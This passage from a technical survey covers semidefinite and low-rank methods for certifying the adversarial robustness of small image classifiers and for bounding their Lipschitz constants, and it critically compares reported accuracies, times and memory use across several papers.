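These figures need more caution than the main ones. According to the caption, the SDP-FO results come from the first 100 test images and the LP results from the first 1,000. But 43.4% and 39.6% are impossible with 100 images, so at least those two results come from a larger sample. The second row also has the same SDP-FO and LP figures as CNN-A-Mix in the main table, 39.6% and 5.8%, although it describes a different network. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. For the rows based on 100 images, the sampling error is as much as ten percentage points either way.

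The network in the third row was trained purely adversarially at twice the tested perturbation. Its verified accuracy was 38.9% with the LP relaxation and 40.0% with SDP-FO, a difference well within the sampling error, so hours of semidefinite optimisation gained almost nothing over a linear program. However, its clean accuracy was 56.4%, while CNN-A-Mix-4 in the main table had 67.8% clean and 47.8% verified accuracy. A network that the LP handles badly can therefore still be the better one to deploy with a tighter verifier.

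At ε = 8/255, the perturbation size usually used to test empirical robustness on CIFAR-10, SDP-FO reached 18.0% verified accuracy with adversarial training and 9.0% with mixed training, although mixed training gave almost ten points more clean accuracy. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 cut verified accuracy from 87.8% to 43.4% but PGD accuracy only from 95.2% to 80.0%, even though the network tested at 0.3 had been trained with larger perturbations. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues hoped that a scalable solver would settle whether an adversarially trained convolutional network that had withstood many attacks on MNIST was truly robust. SDP-FO nearly settles this for CNN-A-Adv at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 more than a third of the test images survive the PGD attack without a proof.

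## Low-rank factorisation as another way to save memory

SDP-FO never stores the matrix P of the relaxation, because it works on the dual problem. Low-rank factorisation saves memory by storing P in compressed form instead. A positive semidefinite matrix of rank r equals UUᵀ for some matrix U with N + 1 rows and r columns, and a solver can search over U directly. Burer and Monteiro proposed this for general semidefinite programs in 2003, and it is often called the Burer-Monteiro method. It needs very little memory, but the search becomes nonconvex, and its result is not by itself a proof.

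### A thin factor in place of the matrix

The symmetric matrix P, of order n = N + 1, has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, while U has nr. For a network with 784 pixels and 200 hidden units, P has about 486,000 free entries, and a U with ten columns has 9,850. With 10,000 activations, a ten-column U takes less than 1 MB in double precision, about a thousandth of what the full matrix P takes.

Writing P as UUᵀ makes it positive semidefinite automatically, because wᵀUUᵀw is the squared length of Uᵀw and cannot be negative. The solver therefore doesn't have to enforce this condition and needs no eigenvalue computation while it searches.

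The rows of U are the vectors that replaced the activations in the geometric view of the relaxation. Rotating them so that the row for the constant 1 becomes (1, 0, …, 0) does not change P. In each of the remaining rows, the first entry is then the value of an activation, and the other r − 1 entries are extra coordinates with no counterpart in the network. When r = 1, there are no extra coordinates and the problem is the exact verification problem.

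A small r can be enough. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU*, recall a theorem that a semidefinite program with m linear constraints has an optimal solution whose rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m. The program for the network above has about 600 constraints, counting the ℓ2 ball and three per hidden unit, so some optimal P has rank 34 or less.

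The constraints are now quadratic in U, so the feasible set is no longer convex and a solver can stop at a suboptimal point. The one-ReLU example maximises φ = z − x with z = ReLU(x) and x between −1 and 1. The maximum is 1, at x = −1, but φ is 0 for every x ≥ 0. A rank-one search that starts at x = ½ finds that small moves don't raise φ, so it stops and reports 0, with no indication that φ can reach 1.

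Even finding the true optimum of the rank-r problem would not give a proof, for the same reason that an unfinished search over P does not.

### How the multipliers give a bound

Chiu and Zhang get the proof from the multipliers. A solver for constrained problems returns a multiplier for each constraint along with its solution, and these multipliers form a candidate dual point. Their bound is on the margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong class's, or −φ, so the specification holds if the bound is positive:

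margin ≥ z₀ + R²·min(0, λmin(S(y, z))).

In this formula only, y and z are multipliers, not activations. The multipliers y belong to the inequalities, z to the equations, and z₀ to the condition that the corner entry of P is 1. S is the symmetric matrix of order N + 1 that collects the coefficients of the Lagrangian, and R² is an upper bound on the trace of P.

The formula uses the same eigenvalue shift as SDP-FO, with R² in place of N + 1. It holds for every y ≥ 0, even if the nonconvex search finds a poor solution. R must be a valid bound on the activations, which can be computed from intervals on them.

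Chiu and Zhang prove that the rank-r problem is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation. However, the dual problem is the same for every r, so the bound from the formula can never be better than the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation. Factorisation saves memory and time but does not close any of the relaxation gap.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack and use the resulting activations as the first column of U. Fill the other columns with small random numbers.
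2. Solve the rank-r problem with knitro, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear programs, and keep the multipliers.
3. Set negative entries of y to zero and compute the smallest eigenvalue of S.
4. If the eigenvalue is close enough to zero, return the bound. Otherwise add a column to U and go back to step 2.

SDP-FO starts from the interval bound and improves it, whereas this method starts from an attack and tries to show that no relaxed solution does much better.

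The new column in step 4 comes from the eigenvector ξ for the negative eigenvalue. If ξ₀ is its entry for the constant, the row of activation i, with value u, gets the new entry t(ξᵢ − uξ₀) for a small t. (Chiu and Zhang's main text has a plus sign here, but the minus sign in their appendix is correct.) Chiu and Zhang prove that, with small corrections to the other entries, this step improves the objective by an amount proportional to t² and keeps all the constraints satisfied.

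In the example, the multipliers at x = z = ½ can be λc = 2 and zero for the rest. In the notation of the earlier sections, the matrix then has the rows (0, 1, −1), (1, 0, −2) and (−1, −2, 4), and its smallest eigenvalue is 2 − √10, about −1.16. Since the trace of the SDP's matrix variable is at most 3, this proves φ ≤ 1.74, far above the 0 where the search stopped. The eigenvector is proportional to (1, −1.58, −0.42), so x and z get second coordinates proportional to −2.08 and −0.92.

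Now x is a vector in the unit disc and can rotate. When x has length one and first coordinate a, the best z gives φ = ½(1 − a), which rises steadily from ¼ at a = ½ to 1 at a = −1. There the second coordinate is zero again, and the solver has reached the true worst case by a path that does not exist at rank one.

Chiu and Zhang report that a rank of at most 10 reduced the gap between the two sides to about 10⁻⁸. But r may have to grow in proportion to √n to guarantee that the gap closes, and other researchers have constructed semidefinite programs on which slightly smaller ranks fail. For n = 985, the factor would still have only a few dozen columns.

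### When the multipliers exist and are unique

The escape step and the claim of global optimality both rely on the solver finding the right multipliers. The usual condition for this is the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), which requires the gradients of all constraints that hold with equality at the solution to be linearly independent. If LICQ holds at a local optimum, exactly one set of multipliers satisfies the first-order optimality conditions there, but otherwise there may be none or many.

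Chiu and Zhang's example of a point with no Lagrange multipliers is essentially the earlier one-variable problem with the constraint z² ≤ 0. They write that solvers tend to fail badly near such a point, either diverging or cycling. Earlier work on low-rank factorisation mostly assumed the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), and their main theoretical contribution is a condition under which it holds for ReLU networks.

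The condition requires that, in the vector y entering each unit, the first coordinate (the ordinary input to the ReLU) is not zero and the extra coordinates are not all zero. The equation z·(z − y) = 0 puts the output vector z on the sphere with diameter y, where the equation's gradient, 2z − y, has the same length as y. The linear constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y restrict only the first coordinate, so their gradients point along the first axis. If the first coordinate of y is not zero, at most one of these constraints can be active. When one is active, the part of 2z − y off the first axis has the same length as the extra part of y, so the two gradients are independent if the extra coordinates of y are not all zero.

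Chiu and Zhang compare the condition to the assumption, made when training ReLU networks by gradient descent, that the search does not land exactly on the kink. The comparison is reasonable for the first part of the condition. The second part fails whenever the extra coordinates are all zero, which happens when the relaxation is exact and its only solution has rank one. The theorem therefore does not cover the images where the relaxation works best.

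The one-ReLU example has this problem at its solution, x = −1 and z = 0, where the gradients of z ≥ 0 and of the ReLU condition both point along z. If λ₀ and λc are the multipliers on these two constraints, any λ₀ ≥ 0 fits, with λc = 1 + λ₀. For λ₀ between 0 and 1, the matrix is positive semidefinite and the bound is exactly 1. For λ₀ = 2, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is −0.69 and the bound loosens to 2.04. A solver that returned the multipliers for λ₀ = 2 would have found the true worst case without proving it.

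This loosens the bound but always keeps it valid. Chiu and Zhang also state their lemma for the relaxation without bounds on the hidden units, so the lemma does not cover the version that did best in their tests.

### Tests on networks with 200 hidden units

Chiu and Zhang tested two versions. BM has no bounds on the hidden neurons, and BM-Full adds bounds obtained by solving linear programs for each hidden neuron. Both keep every pixel within its valid brightness range. Chiu and Zhang ran both versions on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory.

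The three networks come from Salman and colleagues and classify MNIST digits using two hidden layers of 100 units each. ADV was trained adversarially, LPD was trained against an LP bound, and NOR was trained normally. The competing methods include the best possible LP relaxation and α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with a search that splits the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the number of images out of 1,000 that each method proved robust to ℓ2 perturbations and its average time per image.

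| Network, ℓ2 radius | Survive PGD | BM-Full | BM | α,β-CROWN | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| ADV, 1.3 | 614 | 569 (38 s) | 559 (28 s) | 399 (94 s) | 25 (10 s) |
| ADV, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| LPD, 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 708 (29 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| LPD, 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 350 (23 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |
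| NOR, 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 866 (21 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
| NOR, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, 77.4% of images withstand the attack. BM-Full proves 76.2% robust, leaving 12 images in 1,000 undecided, while α,β-CROWN proves 67.2% and the LP 20.9%. At larger radii, BM-Full's lead over α,β-CROWN widens, but so does its gap to the attack. Chiu and Zhang say BM-Full takes 5 to 10 times as long as the LP, though their measurements range from about 4 to 16 times.

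Semidefinite methods are well suited to ℓ2 perturbations because a single quadratic constraint describes the ℓ2 ball exactly. Under ℓ∞ perturbations the advantage mostly disappears. On ADV with ε = 0.1, BM-Full and α,β-CROWN each proved 791 images robust, but BM-Full took 87 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 2. With ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN proved 535 robust and BM-Full 484. On the other two networks, BM-Full matched α,β-CROWN or proved up to 37 more images robust, but in most cases it took many times as long.

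The ℓ∞ figures also allow a rough comparison with SDP-FO, since ADV appears to be the network that Dathathri and colleagues call MLP-Adv-B. At ε = 0.1, SDP-FO verified 79.2% of their 500 images, and BM-Full verified 79.1% of its 1,000. SDP-FO needed up to 15 minutes per wrong class on a data-centre GPU, while BM-Full took a minute and a half for all classes on a laptop. The samples differ, and BM-Full had the advantage of tighter bounds on the hidden units and the limit on pixel brightness. Even so, low-rank factorisation looks like the faster way to solve the relaxation on a network of this size.

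Deeper networks depend more on the hidden bounds. Chiu and Zhang computed average bounds for adversarially trained networks with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers of 100 units. BM became loose at six layers and was looser than the LP at nine, while BM-Full stayed much tighter than the LP at all three depths. Ueda and colleagues found that the hidden bounds were unnecessary in networks with 20 units per layer, but at 100 units deleting them appears to make the result much looser.

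The method has not scaled as far as its memory use would allow. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a bound-propagation method from the same group, reports new tests of BM-Full on nine networks under ℓ2 perturbations. On the smallest, a fully connected MNIST network, BM-Full verified 53% of 200 images and took 0.3 hours per image. The upper limit from PGD was 54%. BM-Full was too slow to evaluate on the eight convolutional networks. The paper gives its computational complexity as cubic in the number of hidden units.

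A likely reason is that knitro, unlike a first-order solver, solves a linear system at each Newton-type step, and the constraints of a dense layer link every unit to the whole previous layer. The factor U is small, but the linear systems grow with the number of constraints, as they do in an interior-point method. The factorisation could also be used with a first-order solver, but for verification that solver would have to satisfy thousands of quadratic equations accurately enough to yield good multipliers.

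### A tighter relaxation with the same factorisation

The factorisation cannot improve on the relaxation, so a more recent proposal applies it to a tighter one. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, describe each unit by two non-negative numbers, its output z and the difference z − y, whose product is zero. If every entry of the vector is non-negative, so is every product of two entries. They prove that the verification problem is exactly equivalent to a convex program in which P must have the form BBᵀ with no negative entry in B. Such matrices are called completely positive, and even testing whether a matrix is one is NP-hard.

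The doubly non-negative relaxation only requires P to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. It is still a semidefinite program, with one additional inequality for each pair of entries, and is at least as tight as the 2018 relaxation. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Brown and colleagues in which leaving out the non-negativity constraints led to relative errors between 10² and 10⁴. The paper also shows that the new conditions shrink the set of allowed outputs in the two-ReLU example that separates the SDP from the LP.

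Zhang and colleagues write P = YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and solve the resulting problem with knitro. The certificate is hard to obtain because, with the pairwise inequalities, LICQ fails and the multipliers are not unique. If the row of Y for some entry is zero, as it is for an inactive unit in an exact solution, then all the products of that entry with the others are zero, so all their inequalities are active at once. The gradients of these inequalities involve only the two numbers in that row, so at most two of them can be linearly independent.

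The solver returns one set of multipliers from a family. If the matrix S built from them has a negative eigenvalue, the result is inconclusive, because another set in the family might give a positive semidefinite S. This happened in the one-ReLU example with λ₀ = 2.

Zhang and colleagues therefore search the family. With Y fixed, they maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S over all multipliers that satisfy three conditions:

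- SY = 0, which says that Y is a stationary point for these multipliers
- a multiplier can differ from zero only if its inequality is active
- the multipliers of the inequalities have the right sign

Under these conditions the dual value equals the value at Y, so only the sign of the eigenvalue remains to be checked. If the maximum is zero or more, Y is globally optimal and its value is a valid bound. If the maximum is negative and the relaxation satisfies a regularity condition such as strict feasibility, Y is not optimal. In the example, the search would choose a λ₀ between 0 and 1 and obtain the exact bound. Because a numerical solver satisfies the first two conditions only approximately, Zhang and colleagues allow violations as large as those in the solver's output.

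The search is a convex problem with a nonsmooth objective, very similar to the one that SDP-FO solves. But Zhang and colleagues convert it back into a semidefinite program of the same size as the original relaxation and solve it with MOSEK, so computing the certificate currently needs the memory that the factorisation saved. A first-order method could stop early, because any multipliers with a positive semidefinite S would be enough, but they leave this step to future work.

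The networks in the tests are tiny. The main test uses networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and one output, whose weights and offsets are drawn at random between −1 and 1. Both inputs range from −1 to 0.1. Over 100 such networks, the two-column method matched the exact answer from mixed-integer programming in 95% of cases, and the certificate correctly identified those cases. The ordinary SDP relaxation left clear gaps to the exact answer.

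Zhang and colleagues then varied the width of the single hidden layer, and separately the number of hidden layers of four units, testing 100 random networks of each size. The method found the global optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the size. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most of the failures were local optima. Local optima are dangerous because their values overstate the safety margin, but the certificate never accepted one. It missed 0.075% of the queries in which the bound was exact, because MOSEK ran out of time.

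The timing test used a different family of networks, with k inputs, k hidden layers of k units and k outputs. All weights were 1, all offsets were 0, and the input was a single point. MOSEK's time on the full relaxation grew roughly cubically, and the solver ran out of memory at k = 11. Zhang and colleagues describe the factorised version's time as growing linearly, although it was slower than MOSEK on the smallest networks.

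At k = 11 the network has 143 inputs and units. With two numbers for each, the matrix has order about 300 and there are roughly 45,000 pairwise inequalities. An interior-point solver's linear system has one row per inequality and takes about 16 GB. The factorised problem avoids that system but keeps the inequalities, whose number grows with the square of the network's size, so linear growth is unlikely to last. The timings also leave out the search for a certificate, and with a single input point there is nothing to verify. There is good evidence that the relaxation is tight on small random networks, but nobody has yet shown that it stays almost exact on trained ones, or that the method is fast on a network of practical size.

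### General-purpose solvers that save memory

Optimisation researchers have built solvers for much larger semidefinite programs than any of these. *Scalable Semidefinite Programming* (Yurtsever, Tropp and colleagues, 2019) presents SketchyCGAL, which keeps the problem convex without ever storing P. Each step computes one approximate eigenvector w, as SDP-FO does, and moves P slightly towards a multiple of wwᵀ. The solver tracks only the constraint values and a sketch, which is the product of P with a thin random matrix. At the end it reconstructs a low-rank approximation of P from the sketch. With d constraints and a sketch of R columns, it needs storage of order d + Rn.

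SketchyCGAL solved the MAXCUT relaxation on hardware comparable to a laptop for a graph with over 20 million vertices, where P has more than 10¹⁴ entries. For 10,000 activations, d = 40,000 and R = 10, the sketch and the constraint values would take about 1 MB.

High accuracy is difficult to reach with this approach. Yurtsever and colleagues aim for moderate accuracy and compare their solver with others on MAXCUT at a relative error of 10%. The number of matrix-vector products in their guarantee grows as ε^(−2.5), where ε is the error, so one more correct digit can take about 300 times as many. This matters for verification because even tiny eigenvalue errors shift the bound. The reconstructed P is also not a proof of the bound, so a verifier would have to take the solver's multipliers and repair them with the eigenvalue shift.

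The fastest low-rank solvers now run on GPUs. Han and colleagues built cuLoRADS, which first minimises an augmented Lagrangian over U. This function is the sum of the objective, a multiplier term for each constraint and a penalty on the squared violations. Once the violations are small enough, the solver writes P as the product of two separate factors and penalises the difference between them. It then updates the factors in turn, which requires only linear systems that an iterative method can solve.

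On one NVIDIA H100, cuLoRADS solved a MAXCUT relaxation with a matrix of order 170 million in under 160 seconds. Directly porting the CPU version to the GPU had made it slower, so most of the development work went into new ways of storing and applying the constraints. *cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 135 times on graph problems with 8.4 million vertices. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) lists ALORA, another solver of this type.

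Nobody seems to have published a run of any of these solvers on a neural network verification problem. Yurtsever and colleagues name robustness certification as an application but test on MAXCUT, phase retrieval and quadratic assignment. Han and colleagues feature MAXCUT and matrix completion, and Aguirre and colleagues test on maximum stable sets, matrix completion and phase retrieval. Boyer and colleagues, who used MOSEK throughout, call cuLoRADS promising and name a conic bundle method as their next step.

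The problem sizes in these papers do not carry over directly to network verification. Each MAXCUT constraint fixes one diagonal entry of P, and the graph's matrix is very sparse. In verification, a ReLU constraint in a dense layer involves a whole row of weights, many constraints are inequalities, and the result depends on the sign of a bound that may be close to zero. However, a network's forward and backward passes supply the operations these solvers need, applied to all r columns of U at once. *Certified Defenses* bounds networks with one hidden layer using almost the same relaxation as MAXCUT, so its bound would be the natural first test.

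## The eigenvalue method applied to Lipschitz constants

SDP-FO and the low-rank methods solve at least one new problem for every image. A Lipschitz constant describes the network as a whole, so a verifier can bound it once and then certify each image after a single forward pass. Semidefinite programs give good bounds on this constant, but they run into the same memory and time limits as the verification relaxation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the eigenvalue form from SDP-FO to get past those limits in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*.

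### From a constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a network f in the ℓ2 norm is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose that L is any upper bound on this constant and that the right class of a clean image beats every other class by a score margin of at least m. The difference between two scores is the dot product of f(x) with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and zeros, and that vector has length √2. A perturbation Δx therefore changes the difference by at most √2·L·‖Δx‖, so the predicted class cannot change as long as

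‖Δx‖ < m/(√2·L).

Halving the Lipschitz constant L doubles the certified radius of every image. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and the usual upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The product is often loose because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true constant is 1.

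### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten the product with a semidefinite program named LipSDP. It compares two inputs. Let Δx be their difference, and let Δy and Δz be the resulting differences in what enters and leaves the ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so Δzᵢ always lies between 0 and Δyᵢ, or equivalently

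Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≤ 0.

This has the form of the quadratic ReLU condition in the verification relaxation, with differences in place of activations.

For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Vz + c and z = ReLU(Wx + b). With a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit and Λ for the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, LipSDP is to

minimise ρ over ρ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0, subject to the matrix with block rows (−ρI, WᵀΛ) and (ΛW, VᵀV − 2Λ) having no positive eigenvalue.

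Multiplying this matrix from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δz) gives

‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² − 2Σᵢλᵢ·Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum, with its minus sign, is never negative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For |x|, choosing λ = (1, 1) and ρ = 1 makes the matrix −uuᵀ with u = (1, −1, 1). This matrix has no positive eigenvalue, so LipSDP finds the exact constant. For deeper networks, the matrix has one block row for the input and one for each hidden layer, and only neighbouring blocks are linked.

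The 2019 paper also offers a version with extra multipliers for pairs of units, which it describes as the most accurate, but that version is not valid. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, attribute the counterexample to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). Two units are enough to show the problem. Suppose both inputs rise by 1 while the first unit is off and the second is on. Then Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 0 and Δz₁ − Δz₂ = −1, so the condition for the pair would require 1 ≤ 0. The program above, with one multiplier per unit, does not use this condition. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still states LipSDP with the set of multipliers from the 2019 lemma, so anyone implementing it from there should keep only the diagonal ones.

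With MOSEK on a nine-core machine with 16 GB of memory, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 500 units in 5 seconds, and of one with 3,000 units in 12 minutes. The time grew almost as the cube of the number of units.

### The trace bound and the penalty

A solver that replaces the matrix condition with an eigenvalue must penalise a positive eigenvalue heavily enough. If the penalty is too small, the minimum falls below the optimum of LipSDP and the result may not be a valid bound. SDP-FO sets the penalty from the intervals on the activations. LipSDP has no such intervals, so Wang and colleagues first had to construct a limit on the trace of P.

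They take a network with a single output, f(x) = vᵀz + c. Scaling Δx and Δz together preserves the ReLU conditions, so they can fix the scale with ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1 and maximise vᵀΔz. The ReLU conditions then imply

Δzⱼ² ≤ aⱼ, where aⱼ is the squared length of row j of W,

because a unit's output cannot change by more than its input. These inequalities are redundant, but with them every P in the relaxation has trace at most 2 + Σaⱼ. In deeper networks, aⱼ also contains the squared spectral norms of all the earlier layers.

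Let γ be the multiplier on ‖Δx‖² ≤ 1 and κⱼ the multiplier on Δzⱼ² ≤ aⱼ. The matrix C has order one plus the number of inputs and hidden units, with block rows

- (Σaⱼκⱼ + γ − ζ, 0, vᵀ)
- (0, −γI, WᵀΛ)
- (v, ΛW, −2Λ − diag(κ)).

If C has no positive eigenvalue, ζ/2 is a valid Lipschitz bound. The problem that Wang and colleagues solve is to

minimise ζ + (2 + Σaⱼ)·λmax⁺(C) over non-negative ζ, γ, λ and κ,

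where λmax⁺ is again the positive part of the largest eigenvalue. They prove that its optimum gives exactly the LipSDP bound. The proof uses the same repair as SDP-FO. If the largest eigenvalue is α > 0, raising γ and every κⱼ by α and ζ by (2 + Σaⱼ)α gives a feasible point whose ζ equals the penalised value. Half the penalised value is therefore a valid bound at every step, provided that the eigenvalue is accurate.

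Wang and colleagues also prove that the bounds on Δzⱼ leave the optimum of LipSDP unchanged. Bounds on hidden units matter more in the verification relaxation because they describe the activations near one image, whereas aⱼ depends only on the weights.

Their program, LipDiff, runs in PyTorch, which computes the subgradients by automatic differentiation. Adam updates the variables, and 15 to 50 Lanczos steps approximate the eigenvector. LipDiff stores C as a sparse matrix and multiplies vectors by it, whereas SDP-FO computes these products by running the network forwards and backwards. LipDiff's starting point gives the product of the layer norms as a bound, just as SDP-FO's gives the interval bound. For |x|, LipDiff starts at γ = 2, ζ = 4 and λ = (1, 1), which proves an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant. Lowering γ to 1 and ζ to 2 proves the exact constant, 1.

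Wang and colleagues treat only the ℓ2 norm. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the simplest conversion for an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε on n pixels uses ‖Δx‖ ≤ √n·ε. On MNIST this makes the certified ε 28 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius. A direct ℓ∞ version looks possible if one replaces ‖Δx‖² ≤ 1 with Δxᵢ² ≤ 1 for every pixel and takes aⱼ as the square of the summed absolute weights of unit j. The input's share of the trace bound would rise from 1 to 784 on MNIST, so eigenvalue errors would affect the bound more. *Certified Defenses*, described earlier, already gives an ℓ∞ bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer.

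### Measured bounds, times and memory

Wang and colleagues compared LipDiff with the product of norms and with MOSEK on five small networks, using the score of a single class for each network. MOSEK ran on the CPUs of a server with 528 GB of memory, and LipDiff ran on the same server's A100 GPUs. The reported LipDiff bounds use an exact eigenvalue at the end, while the variant in the last column computes exact eigenvalues throughout.

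| Network | Order of C | Product of norms | MOSEK | LipDiff | LipDiff, exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) | 4.86 (19 s) |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 1,297 | 9.27 | 4.87 (215 s) | 4.93 (66 s) | 4.89 (42 s) |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 1,809 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s) | 7.76 (238 s) | 7.51 (129 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) | 13.08 (559 s) |
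| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (2,777 s) | 18.52 (stopped at 10 h) |

The paper gives the first network 128 hidden units, but its parameter count and matrix order both fit 256.

Where MOSEK finishes, LipDiff comes within 5% of MOSEK's bound in at most a little over half the time. On the CIFAR-10 network, LipDiff's bound is 58% below the product of norms. The starting point matters a great deal there, since a random start gave a bound of 1,732.

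MOSEK's failure at order 4,021 was probably due more to the modelling software than to interior-point methods. That network has 3,236 hidden units and therefore about as many multipliers, so the Newton system would take less than 100 MB. Fazlyab and colleagues solved a problem with 3,000 units on a 16 GB machine, though perhaps with fewer inputs. Wang and colleagues called MOSEK through CVXPY, a general modelling package, which may have given MOSEK the problem in a form with one unknown per matrix entry.

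They also describe LipDiff's memory use as roughly linear in the order of the matrix, but their figures of 118 MB, 2.6 GB and 60 GB for orders 1,041, 4,021 and 22,529 grow almost exactly as the square. The code stores the full matrix for the exact eigenvalue alongside the sparse one, which would explain the quadratic growth.

The first-order solver SCS took 2,707 seconds on the smallest network and matched MOSEK. On the network with two hidden layers it returned 7.38, slightly below MOSEK's 7.43, so its answer may not be a valid upper bound.

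The largest network tested with LipDiff is AlexNet, an image classifier for the ImageNet dataset, which had to be split. On its three fully connected layers, with a matrix of order 17,409, LipDiff lowered the bound from 67.8 to 22.4. On its last three convolutional layers, with a matrix of order 140,609, the bound fell from 2,887 to 2,355. This second bound is not proved, because it rests on a Lanczos estimate with 9,200 steps; an exact eigenvalue was out of reach. Multiplying the bounds for the two parts gives a combined constant of about 53,000, a reduction of 73%, before counting the earlier layers. That is far too loose to certify anything useful about an image, since it allows a class score to move by 10 when the input to the last six layers changes by a length of only 0.0002.

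### Solving one layer at a time

The block structure of LipSDP offers a way around the large matrix. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Xu and Sivaranjani went further in 2024 and eliminated the layers one after another, as a Cholesky factorisation does. With weight matrices W₁ to W_l, M₀ = I and

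Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

the large matrix condition holds exactly when every Mᵢ up to the last hidden layer is positive definite and the last one also satisfies a small condition that involves the output weights. (Their multipliers are scaled differently from those above.) The Lipschitz bound is then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_l M_{l−1}⁻¹ W_lᵀ.

ECLipsE computes each Λᵢ with a small semidefinite program that accounts for only the next layer. ECLipsE-Fast needs no solver because it uses the formula Λᵢ = 2I/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. Choosing the Λᵢ one at a time can miss the best overall combination, but the resulting bounds were only slightly looser on random networks with 80 units per layer. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product of norms, along with its computation time on a laptop.

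| Layers | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 50 | over 15 min | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | over 15 min | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Wide layers remain difficult. With 50 layers of 300 units, ECLipsE exceeded its 30-minute limit. ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 units per layer in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports the same limitation for methods that cut a network into groups of layers, which helps with depth but not with width. Convolutional layers are very wide when written as matrices, so LipDiff's sparse products are still useful.

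Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipDiff on their random networks and got loose bounds. With 80 units per layer, the bounds were 1.7 to 156 times the product of norms. The worst, with 50 layers of 40 units, was 2.6 million times the product. A solver that starts at the product and keeps its best point cannot do worse than the product, so the runs must have started elsewhere or reported a later, worse step. The published pseudocode does return the value after the last step. The penalty also adds up products of squared norms over all layers, so in a deep network a tiny positive eigenvalue can add an enormous amount to the bound.

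Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, generalise ECLipsE-Fast by multiplying its formula by a factor between 0 and 2 at each layer. For |x|, ECLipsE-Fast, which corresponds to a factor of 1, gives a bound of √2, and the bound approaches the exact value of 1 as the factor approaches 2. They add other closed forms, some based on diagonal dominance, and report that combining them improves on ECLipsE-Fast. They still regard scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

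### One bound for all images or one bound for each

The Lipschitz approach takes far less computation on a test set than verifying each image separately. LipDiff bounded one class score of the CIFAR-10 network in 46 minutes, so ten classes would take about eight hours, after which checking each image takes almost no time. SDP-FO could need years of GPU time for the same test set on a network of roughly this size, though on an older processor. A global constant also covers images that arrive after deployment, which a method that takes hours per image cannot do. And because the verifier needs only one reliable eigenvalue, it can use a slow, rigorous check.

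The drawback is that the bound has to hold at the steepest point anywhere in the input space, including at inputs that look nothing like an image. LipSDP is even looser because its matrix does not include the offsets b, which determine where each unit switches on. Its bound must therefore hold for every possible choice of offsets at once.

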